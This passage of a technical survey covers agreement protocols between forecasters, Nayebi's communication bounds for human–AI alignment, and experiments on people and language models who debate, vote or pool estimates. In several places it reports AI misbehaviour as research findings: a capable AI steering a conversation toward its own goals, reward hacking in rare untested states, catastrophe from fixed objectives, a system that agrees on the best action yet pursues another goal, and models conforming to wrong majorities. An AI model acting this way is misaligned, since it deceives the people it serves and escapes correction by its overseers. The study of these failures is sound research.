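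2. Alice groups the cases by Bob's forecast. In each group she fits a model to her own features, regroups the cases by her model's forecasts and refits, until the error stops falling appreciably.
3. Where her model's squared error is lower than that of Bob's forecast by more than 1/m², she uses it. Elsewhere she copies his forecast.
4. She sends her new forecasts to Bob, who does the same with his features. They stop when a round changes nothing.

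To forecast a new case, they repeat the conversation with the saved models, one number at a time.

Training takes at most m² rounds. This limit is easiest to see when a party applies the test in step 3 to all its groups together, because each round that changes anything then lowers the average squared error by more than 1/m². On the training sample, the final forecasts are within 2 × w⁻¹(3/m) of the best joint rule.

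For linear rules with C = 1, an excess of 0.1 requires m = 19,200. Each forecast then takes 15 bits, regardless of how many features the parties have, but the limit on rounds is about 369 million. The number of training cases that is enough to guarantee similar accuracy on new cases grows with m⁷, which is about 10^30 here. Collina and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest testing first on data of several types, such as images and text.

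### Bayesians with any common prior

The results also apply to Aumann's setting. A Bayesian with a correct prior forecasts at least as well as any fixed rule that uses the same information, and so meets the new condition. The same argument as before extends the guarantee to a single conversation. After K messages, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best joint rule by at most order w⁻¹(K^(−1/3)). The proof also requires the classes to be simple enough to learn from samples.

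For linear rules, the bound is of order C × K^(−1/6). It holds for every common prior, and Collina and colleagues know of no earlier result on agreement that guarantees accuracy without an assumption about the prior. Frongillo and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger guarantee, the pooled estimate, but only for substitutes. In the exclusive-or problem, Collina and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing, but in the profit example a linear formula is exactly right, so the estimates of two Bayesians who keep talking must approach the true profit.

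If the excess were exactly K^(−1/6), reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million messages. Later work uses a simpler argument to show that far fewer are enough.

### Chains of learners

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies learners who act one after another. Each fits a linear regression to its own features and the forecasts it receives, then passes on only its own forecast. Two parties who take turns form such a chain, with Alice at the odd positions and Bob at the even ones.

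The proof doesn't need calibration or groups of days, because a linear regression with a constant term leaves errors that are uncorrelated with each of its inputs, including the previous forecast. The average squared error therefore falls at each step by the average squared gap between successive forecasts, as it does for Bayesians. This error starts at 1/4 or less, so among K messages, some consecutive pair must have an average squared gap of at most 1/(4(K − 1)).

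Suppose Alice sends the second of those two. Her errors are uncorrelated with her own features. They are also nearly uncorrelated with Bob's features, because his errors were uncorrelated with them and her forecast is almost the same as his. An additive joint rule can improve a forecast only by exploiting such correlations. Working through the constants for two parties gives an excess error of at most

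C/√(K − 1).

With C = 1, this is 0.1 after 101 messages, whereas the batch method takes 369 million rounds. The argument also covers two Bayesians who announce exact estimates, because a Bayesian's errors are uncorrelated with everything the Bayesian knows. It therefore improves considerably on the K^(−1/6) rate.

Kearns and colleagues extend the method to decision trees, neural networks and other classes of rules, again using a sum of the learners' rules as the benchmark. Sums are also the only general family that Collina and colleagues show to satisfy weak learning, so for a fixed distribution their more elaborate method has no proven advantage against this benchmark. It can still do better than the benchmark, as in the example where the outcome is 1 only if both coins show heads. There, alternating regressions stay at an error of 1/16, while parties who group days by forecast reach 0.

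In longer chains, the features may be spread over many learners. Let D be the length of the chain, and suppose that any M learners in a row see all the features between them. Kearns and colleagues proved that the last learner's excess error is at most of order M/√D. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) improved this to M²/D in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*. They apply the same argument to only the second half of the chain. The first half has left less error to remove, so the gaps must be smaller. For two parties, this gives an excess of about 16C²/K. When C = 1, this guarantees an excess of 0.01 after 1,600 messages, while the bound above requires 10,001.

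Bateni and colleagues also show that the new rate is the best possible for M of at least 8. They construct features that change direction only slightly from one learner to the next, so each learner can remove only a little of the remaining error. Until the chain is about M² long, the excess may stay above a fixed constant (about 0.00008 in the proof). The construction has to be redone for each length because, for any one distribution, every further M learners reduce the excess by at least a fixed factor, so it eventually shrinks exponentially.

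Depth matters because a learner's feature may become useful only after the learner receives someone else's forecast. Kearns and colleagues prove that for every D, there is a problem with D + 1 features where a linear formula predicts the outcome perfectly, but if each learner sees only one feature, no learner in a network of depth at most D can get its squared error below 1/(D + 1). This limit also applies to a central learner that receives everyone's forecasts at once, however many there are. In their experiments on two real datasets, accuracy quickly approached that of the best model as depth increased. The number of learners contributing to a forecast also often predicted its accuracy well, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

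If a designer can choose the network, linear learners can match the best formula exactly. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, 2026) constructs a fixed network that does so for every distribution of d features. Each learner sees one feature and receives two forecasts. The network has on the order of d² learners and a depth on the order of d × log d.

### Combining forecasts in one step

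A fixed formula that combines one calibrated forecast from each party cannot reliably replace conversation. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study yes-or-no classification and measure accuracy as the share of correct answers. They prove that if such a formula is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except in ties or when another party is completely certain.

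An example with 150 patients shows how averaging can fail.

| Patients | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 10 |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| 90 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. If we classify everyone with a forecast above 50% as ill, each party classifies 120 patients correctly. The average of the two forecasts is 35% for the first 20 patients, who are all ill, so averaging classifies them as healthy and gets only 110 patients right. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

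Bob's 10% is right on average over all 100 patients who receive it, but wrong for the ten about whom Alice says 60%. But when a calibrated party forecasts exactly 0 or 1, it is always right, whatever anyone else says. Peng and colleagues use this to suggest one safe arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. A forecast of 95% would not be certain enough to justify an override.

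Their theorem does not apply to parties who learn from a shared record. After enough cases, anyone could see that patients are ill whenever the two forecasts differ, and a rule based on this is right about 130 of the 150. The conversation protocol does the same in one reply. Bob must forecast well within the group of 50 patients for whom Alice says 60%, so he learns to say 100% for the ten he would have put at 10%, and 50% for the rest.

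Learning how the opening forecasts relate to the outcome is still not always enough. In the example with interference, Alice's best opening forecast is always 1/2, so it reveals nothing about her number. Her information becomes useful only after she hears from Bob. Even if we know the whole distribution, no function of the two opening forecasts has an error below 0.125. Collina and colleagues use this example, with outcomes of +1 and −1, to prove that interaction is necessary. On that scale the lower bound is 1/2, not the 1/4 printed in their proof.

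### Naming actions

Collina and colleagues also adapt the method to parties who name actions, such as treatments, instead of forecasts. The benchmark becomes a class of policies that choose an action based on both parties' features, and utility replaces squared error. The weak learning condition requires that if some joint policy beats the best constant action, Alice or Bob also has a policy that beats that action.

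As before, each party's private forecasts must be right on average for every pair of actions the two parties name in succession. They must now also be right on average when we divide those days further by the action that a given policy in the party's class would have chosen. With three treatments and 1,000 policies, there are 27,000 groups to check in each round, but the learning error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

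After enough days, the final actions' utility is at most 2 × w⁻¹(s) below the best joint policy's, where s is of order 1/√K. Collina and colleagues do not identify a class of policies that meets the new condition as generally as linear rules meet the old one. The earlier game, in which the remainder of a sum determines which of 32 actions is right, fails the new condition because a player who knows only one of the numbers can do no better than guess.

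### When a party has its own aims

All these protocols assume that both parties report honestly. Collina and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might steer the conversation toward its own goals, and they leave protocols that resist such manipulation to future work.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) addresses the problem through competition between several AI systems, none of which needs to share the user's goals. It assumes that some weighted average of the systems' utility functions approximately equals the user's. Suppose a doctor cares only about patients' health, one company's model also favours prescribing a certain drug, and a rival's model is equally biased against it. The biases cancel in the average, so the assumption holds even though the doctor could not safely rely on either model alone. If both models favoured the drug, no weighting would remove the bias.

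## Agreement among many agents with many objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the theory of agreement to model AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. In this model, people and AI systems exchange judgements about several objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, until they roughly agree on all of them. Nayebi asks how much they must communicate when everyone is rational and cooperative and has unlimited computing power.

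In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi gave the principle behind this choice, which is that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, we should avoid it in practice. Nayebi draws two conclusions from this. First, aligning AI systems to "all human values" is intractable, so developers should choose a small set of objectives. Second, reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in ways its designers never intended, will always be possible somewhere, so oversight should concentrate on the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

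### The framework

There are N agents and M objectives. Each objective has its own set of up to D possible states and a function f that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. In chatbot training, for example, a state might be a user's request together with the chatbot's answer, f might measure how honest the answer is, and the agents' messages might be ratings. Each agent has its own prior and its own partition of the states, and knows every other agent's partition. The agents reach (M, N, epsilon, delta)-agreement if every pair of them is in (epsilon, delta)-agreement on every objective.

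| | Aaronson | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | One common prior | A separate prior for each agent |
| Questions | One | M, each with its own states |
| Agents | Two, or N on a network | N, both people and AI systems |
| Knowledge of the others' partitions | Complete | Complete |
| Function to estimate | Given, and the same for everyone | Given, and the same for everyone |
| Time needed to consult an agent | The same for everyone | Can differ between people and AI systems |

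Collina and colleagues had already done without a common prior, by requiring calibration over many cases. Nayebi's agents remain Bayesians in a single conversation.

### How the cost grows with M and N

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* states that for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/epsilon)

bits. The factor log(1/epsilon) is the familiar lower bound for two parties and one question. In the proof, Nayebi gives the agents a uniform common prior and adds up this bound over all pairs of agents. The result therefore owes nothing to differences between priors.

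The factor M is easy to justify: if the objectives are unrelated, messages about one don't help with another. The factor N² is more doubtful, because a single message can serve many pairs. Suppose ten agents each hold a random number between 0 and 1 and want to estimate the average of all ten. If each broadcasts the first four binary digits of its number, any two agents' estimates will be within 0.01 of each other. This takes 40 bits, even though there are 45 pairs. Some other question might need N² bits, but adding up the bits each pair would need does not prove it.

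Even if we accept the factor N², the bound is modest for ordinary numbers of objectives. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an epsilon of 0.01, it is about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes. The bound makes agreement intractable only if M is astronomically large, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state. M is then as large as D, which can grow exponentially with the length of a state's description.

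Nayebi calls the model a best case, and argues that noise, irrationality or strategic lying could only make agreement harder. But the model is a best case only in how its agents behave. Its questions are the hardest that the proof can construct, and real objectives may be much easier to agree on. Honesty and helpfulness overlap, for instance, so a rating for one often gives information about the other.

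A reader raised a related objection online. If human values are very complex but a model can work out nearly all of them from its training text, developers would need to supply only a short pointer to what the model had already learned. Nayebi replied that constructing the pointer means resolving the same ambiguity during training, so the bound applies whether the bits are supplied during training or later. The reader agreed but pointed out that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain roughly 10^15 bits. The lower bound for a million objectives and a thousand agents, with epsilon at 0.01, is below 10^13 bits. Most of the training text has nothing to do with values, but the comparison suggests that the number of bits alone does not make alignment infeasible.

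### Constructing a common prior

Nayebi gives a protocol to show that agreement is possible at all. The protocol first finds a common prior and then uses it. Suppose there are three states. Alice learns only whether the state is 3, and Bob learns only whether it is 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's prior | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bob's prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A prior that fits both | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |

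If Alice learns that the state is not 3, she considers states 1 and 2 equally likely. If Bob learns that it is not 1, he considers state 2 three times as likely as state 3. The prior in the last row leads to the same beliefs. Alice and Bob can therefore talk as if they had both started from that prior, though neither did, without giving up any of these beliefs.

Such a prior does not always exist. In the earlier example of a stranger, Alice knows the stranger's sex and Bob knows the stranger's age. Suppose Alice thinks old men are twice as common as young men, but every other comparison either of them makes comes out equal. Bob considers old men as common as old women, and young men as common as young women, while Alice considers old and young women equally common. Together, these three comparisons imply that old and young men are equally common, which contradicts Alice's ratio for men. The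 game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet expressed the condition for such a prior to exist as a set of equations called the canonical equalities, which require the ratios around any such loop of comparisons to multiply to 1.

For each objective, Nayebi's protocol works as follows:

1. The agents announce their expectations along a network that connects everyone, and refine their partitions.
2. They check whether a single prior fits everyone's current beliefs. If none does, they return to step 1.
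3. Once they find one, they adopt it and run Aaronson's protocol for N agents.

Each partition can split at most D − 1 times, so N agents can make fewer than N × D splits between them. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, some partition must split within about N messages. The first stage therefore takes at most order N² × D messages per objective. For the second stage, Nayebi uses the worst network and requires all pairs to agree at once, which gives order N⁷/(delta² × epsilon²). The M objectives also have to share the tolerated failures, so each one gets delta/M. The total is of order

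M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(epsilon² × delta²)

messages. The second term is larger than it needs to be. Nayebi's proof cites Aaronson's bound with delta squared, but Aaronson's bound contains only delta, and using it reduces the term to M² × N⁵/(epsilon² × delta).

The next table sets epsilon and delta to 0.1 and all hidden constants to 1. It starts from ten objectives, five agents and a million states.

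| | Lower bound (bits) | First stage (messages) | Second stage (messages) | Second stage with Aaronson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 10, N = 5, D = 1 million | 830 | 250 million | 780 billion | 310 million |
| M doubled | 1,700 | 500 million | 6.3 trillion | 1.3 billion |
| N doubled | 3,300 | 1 billion | 100 trillion | 10 billion |
| D doubled | 830 | 500 million | 780 billion | 310 million |

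Doubling the number of agents makes Nayebi's second stage 128 times as long, and doubling the number of objectives makes it eight times as long. When D is very large, the first stage is the longest. If it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe a case, D is about 10^30.

### Whether the cost must grow with D

As with two parties, the agents can use far fewer bits by reporting their evidence directly. Each report takes about log₂ D bits, or 100 bits in the last example.

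Nayebi does prove a lower bound that contains D, but only for a restricted class of protocols. Let ν be the prior distance, which for two single priors is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. In the three-state example it is 1. The bound is of order

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/epsilon))

bits. It applies when the agents first establish a common prior through Hellman and Samet's equations, for certain arrangements of partitions, and when each bit of a message is at most a fixed factor more likely in one state than in another. Nayebi considers the last condition natural, because agents usually change their beliefs gradually. But it excludes a plain, reliable answer to a yes-or-no question, since "yes" has no chance of being sent when the true answer is "no". The bound therefore does not cover agents who simply report what they have seen.

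Nayebi proves a bound of order M × N² × (ν + log(1/epsilon)) for a wider class, in which the agents' beliefs end up closer together than they began. Since ν is at most 1 here, this bound barely differs from the general lower bound.

### Disagreement that no message can remove

Constructing a common prior works in the three-state example because the two priors conflict only in ways that no longer matter once Alice and Bob have seen their evidence. Now suppose Alice's prior gives rain tomorrow a probability of 90%, Bob's gives it 10%, and neither has any private information. Alice would say 90% whether or not it was going to rain, so Bob learns nothing about the weather from her announcement, and she learns nothing from his for the same reason. Their partitions never split, no single prior fits both sets of beliefs, and the first stage of the protocol never ends.

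Nayebi's theorem places no condition on the priors that would exclude this case, so its upper bound cannot hold as stated. The error is the claim that disagreement always leads to a surprising message. That is true of people with a common prior, but here Alice and Bob can each predict exactly what the other will say. They would agree after seeing the next day's weather, but that agreement would come from new evidence rather than from their conversation. The protocol can therefore remove differences that come from evidence and work around some differences between priors, but it does not help people who have the same evidence and still disagree, which the common-prior assumption rules out.

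When the first stage succeeds, delta also changes meaning. The second stage limits the probability of failure under the constructed prior, which may not match any agent's own prior. In the three-state example, a failure only in state 3 would have probability 1/7 (about 14%) under the constructed prior, but Alice initially gave that state 60%.

### Limited computation and rare dangers

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi extends Aaronson's sampling trees and noisy messages to many agents and objectives. The upper bound on running time is exponential in about N² × D for the first stage and in M² × N⁷/(delta² × epsilon²) for the second. Even for two agents who already share a prior and have one objective, with epsilon and delta at 1/2, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of subroutine calls has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 11,000 for Aaronson's. Most of the increase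 comes from applying a formula for large networks to a pair.

A separate lower bound concerns rare states. Suppose two agents' priors differ only over a hazard with a probability of one in a million, and they can learn about each other's priors only by drawing random samples. They would have a 0.1% chance of seeing the hazard in a thousand samples, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. In general, Nayebi shows that a sampling-tree protocol can need on the order of 1/ν samples to prepare for the conversation. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

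This is the main support for Nayebi's claim about reward hacking. In a large state space, any finite sample will miss some rare states with very bad outcomes. Nobody will have checked the AI system's objective in those states, so it may reward the wrong behaviour there. Nayebi concludes that no reward function is safe from hacking everywhere, and that overseers should use adversarial tests to examine the most dangerous parts of the state space. These tests can need far fewer samples, provided the testers know where to look. If they can find a group of cases in which the hazard occurs one time in ten, 29 samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it.

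Two agents would need those three million samples to discover that their priors differ on a one-in-a-million hazard, but not to reach (M, N, epsilon, delta)-agreement. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the hazard can change its expected value by at most a millionth, so agents who had never heard of the hazard could still be within 0.01 of each other with probability 99%. Agreement depends on rare disasters only if the objective gives them more weight, as the average loss in the worst cases does. Nayebi says that the framework can model rare events, and leaves open whether agreeing on a measure of risk would take less communication than agreeing on a full expectation.

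Even when testing misses a state, reward hacking occurs there only if the learned objective is wrong in that state and the system acts on the error. A model that has learned to refuse thousands of dangerous requests may well refuse one that nobody tested. But a state that is rare in random samples may become common once a capable system searches for high scores, so the sampling probability can greatly understate the danger.

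In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead attribute reward hacking to incomplete objectives, which omit part of what people want because human preferences are too complex to write down. They note that most examples in earlier research were harmless and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour would be safe. In their account, the danger depends on the system's capability, which Nayebi's sampling bound does not measure.

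### Agreement as a model of alignment

Nayebi's agents may disagree about which state they are in, but not about how good each state is, because f is given. People who argue about whether an answer is harmful often agree on every fact about it but disagree about f itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to three sources: the objectives a system has, the information each party holds, and whose interests count. Nayebi's model is mainly about information. Even if one treated the right definition of harm as an unknown fact and made it part of the state, two people with different priors about that fact and no further evidence would be in the same position as Alice and Bob with the rain.

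There may also be no single right f. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique target that stays fixed over time. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), ethics experts could agree completely about which values matter and how to combine them, and still find several weightings of efficiency and fairness permissible. In that case, agents could exchange everything they know without arriving at one correct number.

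Some researchers avoid the problem by giving up the common target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes work on pluralistic alignment in which different groups set their own targets instead of combining them into one. If each AI system has to agree only with its own users, the number of pairs that must agree no longer has to grow with N². Nayebi has similarly argued online that people mostly need AI systems to agree with them, not with each other, so the number of objectives matters more in practice than the number of agents.

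The model also assumes that people and AI systems divide the world into the same states and know each other's partitions. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) predicts that this assumption will fail for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. It argues that such systems will perceive and act in the world so differently from people that the two will typically lack a shared framework for agreeing on values, much as people and other animals lack one. Without shared states, the agents could not set up Nayebi's protocol.

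Even perfect agreement would not determine what an AI system does. A system could predict exactly how people would rate each of its answers and still pursue some other goal. Nayebi notes that f can instead indicate which action is best, so that the agents agree on actions, but a system can agree about the best action without taking it. The model assumes cooperation here, which Nayebi defends as part of the best case.

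The lower bounds limit alignment only if alignment requires agreement, and sometimes it doesn't. A system can obey an instruction to shut down even if it values shutting down much less than the person giving the instruction does. Nayebi's preferred target, corrigibility, is of this kind. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by people and passes the same property on to any systems it creates. In follow-up work, Nayebi gives these requirements priority over the reward for the task. People and AI systems would then have to agree on only a few objectives and could leave many other disagreements unresolved.

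## How people and language models behave when they exchange estimates

The agreement theorems apply only when each party's estimates are right on average given the other's last message, and both parties honestly report what they believe. For talking to make them more accurate as well as bring them into agreement, each must also know something the other does not. In a laboratory, experimenters can hand out the information and reward honest answers, so the main thing left to test is how people use one another's messages.

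### People who see one another's choices

In *Public and private information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) compared people with perfect Bayesians in a process much like the standard protocol. Each person received private evidence and acted on it. The experimenters then published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, everyone acted again, and so on. Perfect Bayesians would eventually pool all their information. The theory roughly predicted what people did, but people learned less efficiently than Bayesians would have and pooled only part of what they knew.

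In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) measured how much weight people give to others' information, using a version of the exclusive-or problem. Each subject bets on whether two hidden bits match. Subjects first receive a private, imperfect clue about one bit, and then everyone sees a series of public clues about the other. As the public clues settle the second bit, the estimates of people with different private clues move further apart, even if they reason perfectly. If the private clues are right 70% of the time, for instance, some people will end up thinking a match is 70% likely and others 30%.

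In the last round, subjects saw what the five others in their group had chosen in every earlier round. This was enough to work out the others' clues and agree, but a sizable minority still disagreed. On average, subjects weighted their own information more than twice as heavily as the others'. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that Georg Weizsäcker found a similar ratio when he pooled the results of a different kind of experiment.

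Subjects' estimates were not calibrated given the other's message. The other conditions held, since the experimenters gave subjects a common prior by showing them the urns that the clues came from, and nobody could gain by misleading the others. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a clue that is right 70% of the time. Hers points to yes, and his choice reveals that his points to no. The clues cancel out, so her estimate should be 1/2. If she gives his clue half the weight of her own, her estimate is about 0.6, but the answer is yes in only half of such cases.

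Subjects did not discount the same kind of information when the experimenters presented it directly, so they seem to have doubted other people's reasoning. Some doubt was reasonable, because about 20% of subjects favoured one answer in the first round, when nobody had grounds to prefer either. But these same subjects gave their own information more than ten times the weight of other people's. The rest gave their own only 50% more weight, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most subjects may therefore have been fairly close to what the theorems require.

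### People advised by AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare people working with AI systems against the better of the two working alone. On average the combination did worse, by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

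These losses suggest that people's replies are not calibrated. If a person's reply is calibrated given the AI's message, its average squared error is no higher than the message's. So people who do worse than the AI whose advice they have just read are overruling it in the wrong cases or by too much. In a typical experiment of this kind, the AI makes one recommendation and the person then decides, so the results cover only the first reply in a conversation.

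*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, covering 2,133 written cases. The combined lists were more accurate than those of individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different kinds of errors. No physician or model revised a diagnosis after seeing another, so the study supports only the condition that each side contributes something different.

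Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar subject, before and after reading a debate. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns. The five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the subject. In the main experiment, the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which was false in half the sessions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

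This design deliberately violates honest reporting, since one debater has to defend a falsehood and neither may change sides. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody can simply trust the AI's answer, but although people learned from the debate, they remained far less accurate than an AI working alone. GPT-5.2, one of the study's weaker judges, was right 84.8% of the time before it read any debate.

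### Discussion or a vote

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers, and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a majority vote on the first answers. The experiments used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
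|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually did better than a single agent, but voting did better still, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where five copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 99% right by voting but only 67% after five rounds of debate in which each copy saw all the others' answers. One copy alone got 81%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best forms of debate did almost equally well. Debate beat voting on some tests, including the medical questions, where it led by about two percentage points when the agents also played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

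Choi and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent adds to each answer's count the number of agents who gave that answer. Suppose all five agents start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which raises the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. In this kind of process, called a martingale, the probability may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its average across debates stays the same.

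A Bayesian's estimates also form a martingale, yet Bayesians become more accurate as they talk. A Bayesian who does not know whether it will rain expects no change, on average, in the estimated probability of rain, but on days when it does rain, the estimate rises on average as evidence comes in. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, even the probability of the *correct* answer stays constant on average, so the agents learn what the group tends to say but nothing about the truth. This plausibly describes identical models that have read the same question, because none has information the others lack. The theorem requires that an agent's peers be, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent is.

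A vote works because independent errors partly cancel out. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the group is right 60% of the time, which is eight percentage points worse than voting. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several later studies in which the gains from debate were unstable and often came more from combining answers than from exchanging them.

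Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested larger models in a setting closer to the standard protocol, with probabilities as messages. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a forecasting tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and revised their own once. Each group's score was the log loss of its median forecast, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 1/2 scores 0.693.

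| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for four comparisons. The pattern still fits the theory, since different models can correct one another's errors and copies of the same model mostly cannot. The experiment was also meant to test whether models pool different information, but the extra information did not improve forecasts even before the discussion, so the models had little useful information to pool. The forecasts were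 fairly well calibrated before and after the discussion. However, Schneider and Schramm checked calibration over all forecasts together, while conversation calibration requires checking it separately for each message from the other models.

### Agreement through conformity

Agents can also agree because they yield to one another. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) examines how often a language model yields when other agents are wrong. When four agents gave a wrong answer and none gave the right one, the rate was 80% by the study's main measure and 68% in a variant. Yielding can be reasonable, because four agents who agree are often right. But it violates calibration if the model yields regardless of how often such majorities are right.

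Carro and colleagues found signs of this when panels of three to seven language models judged their debates. In panels of similar models, a lone correct judge gave up the right answer more often than a lone mistaken judge adopted it, even though the judges who started out right were more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. No method of discussion or voting significantly improved the accuracy of the model panels, whereas weighted votes among people who had read the debates raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

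Language models may also agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares simulated groups with human ones on the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. The researchers first adjusted the simulation so that its groups improved their answers about as often as 400 human groups had, which was 35.8% of the time. Even with this adjustment, the simulated groups reached consensus more often than 100 other human groups did.

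In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), two copies of a model play characters with opposing opinions. Whether they agree at a given turn depends mostly on the previous turn, although both can see the whole conversation. A short memory need not prevent agreement, since conversation calibration also depends only on the last message. But the characters' opinions came from their instructions, not from evidence, so the assumption of honest reporting doesn't hold and their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

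### Groups whose members know different things

Discussion should help most when each member knows something that the others need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems. In one, four agents must choose an evacuation route. All of them know facts that favour a bridge or a tunnel, but one also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do, so they are complements in the sense of the earlier theory.

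Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. People have the same difficulty, but less severely. On three of the problems, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.8% to 23.3%, while GPT-4.1 with all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1.

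The agents in these groups don't lie, but they agree on the option that the shared facts favour before the decisive facts come up. This resembles a false consensus among Bayesians, except that Aumann's Bayesians have the advantage of knowing what kinds of evidence the others might have seen, while the HiddenBench agents don't know that their information differs. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three problems from 23.3% to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

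Li and colleagues then changed the discussion itself, using 18 of the problems.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, for two rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

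The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. Aaronson's protocol avoids full disclosure because it can take a lot of communication, but it takes almost none when each agent holds only a few sentences of evidence.

Asking some agents to dissent had mixed effects. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different problems. Newer models may do better in groups, but not simply because they reason better individually. The GPT-5 models in the study performed well when they had all the facts, yet in groups they did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

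### A direct test of conversation calibration

Shi and colleagues tested whether conversation calibration helps language models work together. Two agents must find the way through a maze of 36 squares. One sees half of the squares and the other sees the rest. They discuss each move for up to four rounds, sending either the move they prefer or a probability for every possible move. The last speaker's preferred move counts as their joint choice. They succeed only if every move is right.

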